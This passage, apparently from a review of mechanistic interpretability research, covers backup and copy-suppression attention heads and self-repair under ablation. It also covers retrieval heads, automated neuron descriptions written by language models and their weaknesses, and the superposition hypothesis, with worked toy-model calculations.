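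When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because eight other heads now raised her score. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved somewhat like name movers, but two attended equally to both names, and one tended to copy "John". These backup heads change what they do when the name movers are missing, unlike neuron B in the toy example of "le" and "the", which did the same thing whether or not neuron A was there. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

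### A head that suppresses copying

The negative name movers seem counterproductive because they lower the score of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text like GPT-2's training data. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. The head detects this predicted repetition, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which helps the model predict "war". In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated word is the correct answer, so the head makes the prediction worse.

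To measure how much of the head's behaviour this description covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently considered most likely to come next, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

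share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

The share was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of its effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. The description also doesn't specify exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

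Even so, this is better evidence for a single job than exists for most of the neurons in earlier searches, because it covers the head's behaviour on all kinds of text. It also shows that narrow tests can produce misleading names. Researchers had already called heads like this one "negative name movers" in one task and "anti-induction heads" in another, although one rule explains both behaviours.

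### Self-repair and ablation

Copy suppression also explains part of why removing the name movers did so little damage. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers are no longer copying it.

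Researchers call such compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If replacing the head's output with its output from an unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The model compensated for many heads in the later layers, but usually only in part, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

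Rushing and Nanda found two causes of self-repair that don't involve backup heads. Removing a head often makes the final residual vector shorter, and normalisation then enlarges what is left, including the other contributions to the right answer. By their rough estimate, this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. The other cause is a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3. The backup heads also move names in other kinds of text when nothing has been removed.

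Two recent studies disagree about how to describe backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant components that have to be looked for in a damaged model. In their version of the experiment, Mary's lead was 2.57, and removing the name movers reduced it by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups, they measured how much more each head mattered once the name movers were gone. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method also found useful backups in eight models other than GPT-2.

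Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup component switches on when a main one fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite statement. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure would do nothing at first and then jump. Of those 68, 52 helped the answer more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these "counterweights" because they see them as opposing the signal all along.

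Seven of the ten testable heads in the indirect-object circuit followed the same pattern. But a backup head that gradually becomes more active would also meet the definition of a counterweight, so the result is better evidence against a sudden switch than against backups. Either way, ablation measures only the loss the model cannot make up for, which may be much smaller than the component's normal contribution. The compensation can be large even in bigger models. When *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that copy information from earlier text in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the right answer's lead over its competitor. Of this, 0.51 came from components other than copy-suppression heads.

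### Heads with several jobs

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that does two unrelated things. In some passages, it promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". In others, it promotes the acronym of words that appeared earlier.

Estimates of how common heads with one job are vary widely. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% do at least two things. The true share may be lower, because a head that applies one rule to many subjects could have features that look unrelated. An ablation test confirmed that one of the heads has two separate roles.

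*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) tested heads' weights for 20 relations, such as translation or a country's capital, grouped into four broad categories. Of the heads that matched at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL, 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B matched more than one category. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, says that heads take on more functions as models grow. The figures count against that claim, but not decisively, because the test would miss any function outside the 20 relations.

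A head that does one job can also appear to do two. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) reports that in BERT, an average of 71% of the heads with a grammatical role also had a "local" role, meaning they attended to nearby words. Heads that linked a subject to its verb often also attended to the next word. Because a verb often comes right after its subject, a head that only attends to the next word could get both labels.

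Newer models have both specialised and shared heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads with specific functions in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as well as a few "general-purpose" heads that helped with different grammatical phenomena and language pairs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates task-specific heads from a few "universal" ones, mostly in the first two layers. Removing one universal head from Llama 3.1 8B made the model assign extremely low probabilities to every option in multiple-choice tests.

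An attention head used in every task may still have only one job, if that job is basic enough. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found that all six shared 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, although few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

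### Retrieval heads

A model that answers questions about a long document has to find the relevant passage and copy information from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, such as one saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked the model about it. Each time the model produced a token of the answer, they checked which heads gave their strongest attention to that same token in the hidden sentence. A head's score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies in this way, averaged over about 600 tests. They called heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads, and these made up between 3% and 6% of the heads in every model.

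Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads did far less damage. With only some of the retrieval heads switched off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. In Mistral 7B, switching off retrieval heads also harmed answers about news articles and step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question, but hardly affected answers given directly from memory. Models further trained for chat or for longer texts kept largely the same retrieval heads as the originals.

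The score counts only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can therefore miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, for example when the model paraphrases. The paper also cites evidence that the heads found by copying in one domain carry over poorly to others.

An average can also hide changes from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Wu and colleagues' criterion to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads did the copying at any one step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at some point. In Qwen3-8B, it was about 20 at any one step and 415 of 1,152 overall. The sets of heads for neighbouring tokens overlapped by only 0.28 in Llama and 0.37 in Qwen, on the same measure that Verma and colleagues used for language neurons.

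Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses much of what happens. In Llama, the heads active at a given step had an average overlap of 0.35 with the 20 highest-scoring heads. But with sets of 13 and 20 heads, this means that about nine of the 13 active heads were on the list. The criterion for counting a head as active also exaggerates how much the set changes between steps, because a head drops out as soon as another token gets slightly more of its attention.

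Their ablation is harder to dismiss. At each step, they had the model generate a token, noted which heads had copied it, switched those heads off and ran the step again. This did far more damage than switching off an equal number of heads from the top of the fixed list. The comparison favours the changing set, since the researchers picked its members after seeing what the model was about to copy. Still, it shows that the heads with the highest averages can't do all the copying by themselves. As the researchers switched off more of the active heads, between four and seven heads from the fixed list became active in their place, but the model's accuracy still fell to zero.

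Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, report that retrieval behaviour is stable enough to identify the heads from one long text. They let only 15% of the heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models attend to a whole text, and limited the rest to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. After a few hundred steps of further training, the models were almost as accurate as before. An older method that restricts the same share of heads without training lowered the average score on a collection of long-text tasks only from 53.8 to 53.0, but lowered the score on one set of questions that depends heavily on retrieval from 38.3 to 29.2.

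The two findings are compatible. A model seems to have a stable group of heads that can reach far back into a text, but which heads in that group copy a particular word varies. Zhou and colleagues' 15% is also about three times the share that Wu and colleagues counted as retrieval heads. A pool of perhaps a hundred or more heads therefore handles retrieval, and no single head in it is responsible for any particular fact.

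## Automatic descriptions of every neuron

In the searches for facts, languages, refusals and retrieval, researchers chose a function and looked for the components that perform it. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI started with the neurons instead. They set out to describe what every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, responds to. The model has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), far too many for people to inspect, so the researchers had GPT-4, a much larger model, write the descriptions.

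### Describe, predict and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, took each neuron through three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the passages that activate the neuron most, with the activation on every token, and writes a short description of what sets the neuron off.
2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
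3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The passages in the first step were the five with the highest activations out of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The score in the third step is a correlation. If s is the simulated activation on a token and a is the real one,

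score = average of (s − mean of s)(a − mean of a) / (standard deviation of s × standard deviation of a)

A score of 1 means the predicted and actual activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means the predictions are useless. The square of the score is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.8 means they account for 64%.

The researchers also tried a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved:

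ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If fixing the neuron at its average changes the predictions by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This test requires a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Mostly low scores

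When OpenAI announced the project, it reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, which is well under 1% of the total. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variation. A score of 0.718 was higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and for larger models.

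Even these scores make the descriptions look better than they are. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random passages might not activate the neuron at all. The researchers therefore scored each description on ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The simulator can score well on this mixture just by distinguishing the passages that activate the neuron most from those that hardly activate it.

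A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no simple pattern to find. GPT-4 did write worse descriptions than people, and asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its description raised the scores. Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt. The original prompt lists an activation after every token, which makes the text hard to read. Their best version shows the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens that activate the neuron most. With the weaker GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the two prompts gave 0.121 and 0.124, so the original prompt's format does not explain GPT-4's low scores.

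Lee and colleagues also rated descriptions themselves, without knowing which prompt had produced them. They used neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 and looked at each neuron's activations on example texts. They gave GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. But when GPT-3.5 used such descriptions to predict the activations of neurons selected in the same way, the average correlation was only 0.23. Using GPT-3.5 as the simulator explains some of the gap, but experts can evidently rate a description highly after comparing it with examples even if it is of little use for predicting activations.

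OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. A description records a correlation between text and activation but not the mechanism that produces it, so even one with a high score could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. It also omits the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Other neurons might respond to many concepts, or to a single concept that people have no word for.

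Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that would be easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The scores are high partly because the procedure adjusts each direction to raise its score, but they do show that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe well, and that few of its neurons are among them.

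### One neuron and four collections of text

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had found that a neuron's strongest examples depend on which collection of text is searched. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and recorded the final vector at the marker token BERT puts at the start of each sentence. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in that vector, rather than hidden units in a feed-forward block. For each neuron they studied, they examined the ten sentences with the highest values.

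Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 had its highest values on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and were about a football stadium, an air battle and a record contract. In novels, the top sentences described people taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a misleading name.

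To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

Across the collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences farthest in any given direction within a region are therefore often similar to each other, but the same direction leads to different sentences in another region. Some patterns may also have been subjective, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

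The result for random directions is the most damaging, because it means that finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is special. The result is less surprising for these neurons than it would be for feed-forward neurons, because each feed-forward neuron has its own activation function and nothing comparable singles out the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector. For both kinds of neuron, the pattern found can depend on the text chosen, as Gurnee and colleagues saw with their feed-forward neuron for "prime factors".

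Some of the patterns in these neurons were real. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four collections as the neuron's value rose. But a trend across the whole range of values is hard to spot in ten sentences from one end of that range.

### When the top 20 examples mislead

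The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead even when they all come from a single collection of text. Suppose that 600 excerpts activate a neuron. Sixty of them are about the military, with activations between 5 and 10. The other 540 are about knitting, divorce law and jazz, with activations no higher than 4. The top 60 examples are therefore all about the military, and anyone who reads only the top 20 will conclude that this is a military neuron, even though 90% of the excerpts that activate it have nothing to do with the military.

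The weaker activations also affect the model. A neuron's output is proportional to its activation, so summing its activations measures its total contribution. The military excerpts contribute 60 × 7 = 420 units and the others contribute 540 × 2 = 1,080, or 72% of the total.

OpenAI's score would probably not reveal the mistake. The five passages with the highest activations would all be about the military. Each of the five random passages has a 0.9% chance of being one of the 540, so the chance that the test includes any of them is about 4.4%. The test is much like judging AlexNet's monarch unit by its 60 strongest images.

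A description can also be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but its score will usually be perfect because a handful of random passages is unlikely to contain "2001". EleutherAI likewise criticizes random counterexamples as a weak test of whether a description is too broad.

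### Descriptions as claims about a neuron

Huang and colleagues therefore treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. They randomly sampled 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8, of which there were roughly 1,700 by their count. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the researchers put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron's activation rose above zero. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description.

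On average, 36% of the words that fit a description did not activate the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron did not fit the description. The neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within the sample, neurons with higher scores from GPT-4 did no better on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

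One could object that any activation above zero counts here, however weak. A neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and faintly to many other things would do badly although its description is a fair summary. Huang and colleagues' other results mostly answer this. They trained a probe that chooses the best threshold for a neuron, and then gave the probe several neurons with similar descriptions. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the two error rates and is 1 when there are no errors:

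| Neurons used | F1 for neurons with matching descriptions | F1 for random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with a threshold of zero | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with the best threshold | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4, combined by a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, combined by a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A better threshold hardly helps. A random set of 16 neurons from a layer carries almost as much information about a concept as the 16 neurons whose descriptions match it best, so the information must be spread over much of the layer.

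Some of the errors come from ambiguous wording in the descriptions. If a neuron is described as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate it. Over 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the words "related to", and "pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases from their test, and suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language.

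### Changing the neurons

They then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions imply, with a form of activation patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer "2024". If a neuron carries the year, copying in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran this test on four concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the descriptions: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital.

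For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to it, then patched a growing share of them, starting from the top. These neurons had no more effect than random ones, except when the concept was numbers. Neurons ranked instead by how selectively they activated on the relevant words in the test prompts had far larger effects.

The descriptions do poorly on this test at least partly because they often point to the wrong neurons. The test may also put them at a disadvantage. A neuron that responds equally to every country fits the description "locations" perfectly, but copying its activation from a prompt about France into one about Canada would change nothing. That can't fully explain the result, because the third ranking also selected neurons for responding to the concept in general and did much better.

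The third ranking doesn't support single-neuron explanations either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching one neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

### Several descriptions for each neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, a single description must be incomplete or vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each neuron five descriptions. PRISM ranks text excerpts by the neuron's average activation and takes 1,000 from across the top 1%. It converts each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning and sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes each cluster from its 20 highest-ranked excerpts. For the invented military neuron,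 the top 1% is all 600 active excerpts, so knitting and divorce law could appear.

To measure how mixed a neuron is, Kopf and colleagues turn its five descriptions into vectors and average the cosine similarity of every pair. The cosine of two vectors u and w is

cos = (u · w) / (length of u × length of w)

and it is 1 if they point the same way. A low average means that the descriptions differ and the neuron is probably polysemantic. One neuron in GPT-2 XL scored 0.38, and people who described the same clusters rated its coherence at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. PRISM also found a diverse set of concepts for a neuron in the last layer that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic.

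PRISM always makes five clusters, however many meanings the neuron has, and it sorts excerpts by their overall content rather than by what activates the neuron. A neuron that responds to the word "because" could end up with clusters about cooking, politics and sport. PRISM reduces this risk by marking the most activating words for the model that writes the descriptions, but the score still depends on whether that model identifies what the clusters share.

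To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, and compared the neuron's activation on them with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The result is the share of pairs in which the fitting text activates the neuron more, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions | Average result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, one per neuron | 0.64 |
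| PRISM, one per neuron | 0.75 |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, mean of ten | 0.61 |
| PRISM, best of ten | 0.88 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the 0.85, but the best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single one. With ten texts per description, five descriptions unrelated to the neuron would reach a best score of about 0.61 by luck alone, if their scores varied independently. PRISM does much better than that in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best of five averaged 0.71, but the mean was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The best score also can't show that the five descriptions together cover what the neuron does, because it measures only one of them.

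The fairest comparison allows each method one description per neuron, and there PRISM leads by 0.75 to 0.64. Since that lead can't come from allowing several meanings, it may come from sampling more widely. The test may also favor PRISM, because it averages the neuron's activation over a whole text and PRISM chooses its examples by the same average, whereas OpenAI chose passages by their single most activating token. The difference could also be chance, since the comparison covers only 60 neurons and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

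### Refining descriptions by feedback

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the number of meanings a neuron can have in advance. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment in code". The method groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the highest-scoring version goes forward. The score is again the correlation between simulated and real activations.

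The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures describe the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than other neurons. Refinement raised the average score by about 0.05 in Llama, 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma and 0.10 in Qwen. In layer 5 of Llama, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

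Those gains are measured against NeuronScope's own descriptions before refinement. Liu and colleagues compare the method with single descriptions only through side-by-side examples, so we don't know how much it improves on them, if at all. Choosing the best of up to 40 versions would also raise the score somewhat even if their scores differed only by chance, unless the final score was measured on texts that weren't used to choose the version.

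The examples also raise doubts about the number of meanings NeuronScope assigns to a neuron. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and the name of any town anywhere. These look like one meaning at three levels of generality, because the last description, if correct, would make the other two unnecessary.

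PRISM's and NeuronScope's scores measure how well a description predicts activations, so a higher score does not show that the description also predicts the effect of changing the neuron. Bills and colleagues' ablation score comes closer to testing this, but a perfect simulation of the neuron that activates on full stops would get a perfect score whether the neuron capitalises the next word or counts sentences. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream and how later components use it, which is how researchers identified the entropy neurons.

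## Why one neuron takes part in many concepts

Researchers studying image classifiers noticed neurons that respond to unrelated things before researchers looked for such neurons in language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes a 2017 description of one that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network could use far more features than it has neurons, and can store them all by giving them overlapping directions. Most features are absent from any given input, and the network confuses them only when several overlapping ones are present together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, compare this to a small network noisily simulating a larger one that has a neuron for every feature.

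### Importance and sparsity in a toy network

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data, for which they chose the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

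output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how well h matches each of these directions, b adds a constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training minimises

loss = average over inputs of the sum of importance × (true value − output)²

where the sum runs over all features. The importance of a feature stands for how much it would help a real model with its task.

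When the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number it stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare they were.

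The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. If two features have opposite directions, the presence of one gives the other a negative score, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct value for an absent feature. A negative bias b can also cancel small positive interference, but it lowers the scores of features that are present.

### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle is small enough to work out by hand. Three features have directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

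w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying any two of these directions together gives −0.5. With b at zero, the network produces the following outputs:

| Features present | h | Match with each direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First, and second at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
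| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly. When two equally strong features are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when one is only half as strong as the other, it loses the weaker one. When all three are present, h is the same as for an empty input, so no method could recover the features from h. This is the superposition catastrophe that Bowers's networks had to avoid.

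The first number in h rises with the first feature and falls with the other two, while the second number rises with the second feature and falls with the third. If these numbers were the activations of two neurons, both neurons would be polysemantic, even though the three features are unrelated.

Whether the triangle is worth its errors depends on how often features occur together. Suppose all three are equally important and each is present with probability p, always at a value of 1. The squared errors add up to 0.5 when two features are present and to 3 when all three are, so the average loss is

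3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average, p, for the third, which gives a loss of p(1 − p). This equals the triangle's loss at p = 1/3. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the loss is 0.017 for the triangle and 0.09 for dropping a feature. At 50%, the loss is 0.56 for the triangle and 0.25 for dropping a feature.

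The balance also depends on how important the third feature is. At p = 0.1, the triangle works better than dropping the third feature if that feature is at least 13% as important as each of the others, and at p = 0.01, 1% is enough. A network can therefore gain by storing a large number of rare features that each matter very little. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since language models contain information about several of them although their names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text.

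In their experiments, toy networks switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in a shared dimension, or from a shared dimension to one of its own. Larger toy networks arranged their features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy networks, but they are more confident that superposition occurs in real ones.

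### When to expect meaningful neurons

The two numbers in h have no activation function, so they are not neurons in the sense used for language models. Rotating all the columns of W by the same angle leaves WᵀW unchanged, and so every output stays the same. The axes of h are therefore arbitrary, and we have no reason to expect either one to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues apply the same argument to word vectors and the residual stream.

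When an activation function acts on each neuron separately, its effect depends on how the features lie relative to the neuron axes. For example, ReLU changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. A network can therefore benefit from aligning features with the axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

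One experiment tested the strength of this effect by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were somewhat rarer, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two together represented three. Once features were present at most 4% of the time, each one activated a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so every pair was used and each neuron responded to four features. This arrangement is a form of sparse coding.

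That network's task didn't require the hidden ReLU, and the trained network bypassed it wherever possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons came to represent many features of low importance, and when features were present only 0.1% of the time, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

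Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, and their weaker ones came from a mixture of features, as in the invented example of the military neuron.

The activation function encourages features to line up with neurons, but this effect is weak for rare features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, points out that mixing two features hurts a network's performance only when both are present. If they almost never occur together, training does little to separate them, and other influences on the weights can easily outweigh that effect.

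### Nearly perpendicular directions

Features 120 degrees apart interfere strongly, but a network with thousands of neurons can arrange its features so that they interfere much less. A space with d dimensions fits at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with d.

Random directions are enough to show this. Suppose each of a vector's d entries is 1/√d or −1/√d, depending on a coin toss. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is then the average of d random signs, which is typically about 1/√d in size. The chance that it exceeds a tolerance ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Since n vectors form fewer than n²/2 pairs, some choice of n vectors keeps every pair within the tolerance as long as

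n ≤ e^(dε²/4)

A tolerance of 0.2 allows angles of about 78 to 102 degrees. Doubling the number of dimensions then squares the number of directions the formula guarantees, from about 2,100 in 768 dimensions to 4.7 million in 1,536 and 22 trillion in 3,072, which is the number of neurons in a layer of BERT-base.

A network can't use close to 22 trillion features, because small overlaps between features add up when many are present at once. If each feature is present with a fixed probability, adding features increases the number present at once. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the number of features a network can store then grows only in proportion to its dimensions, though it can store more per dimension if features are rarer.

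Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove how many features can be active at once. They use the same formula as the toy network but simplify the task. Every feature is either 0 or 1, and the output only has to show which features are active, not how strongly. They prove two kinds of result for d neurons and n features:

- If features are active independently and at random, and their directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the network almost certainly identifies all the active ones as long as their average number is well below d/log n.
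- If the network has to succeed for every possible set of active features, the limit is on the order of √d. This holds for equiangular directions, which all overlap by the same minimal amount. For random directions drawn from a normal distribution, the guarantee is slightly weaker, on the order of √(d/log n).

One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, the match for an active feature is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 and the match for an inactive one is at most 3/7, so a threshold between these values always separates them. With four active, the match for an active feature can fall to 4/7 and the match for an inactive one can rise to 4/7, so some sets fail. Many larger sets still work, including a set of six features that the paper illustrates.

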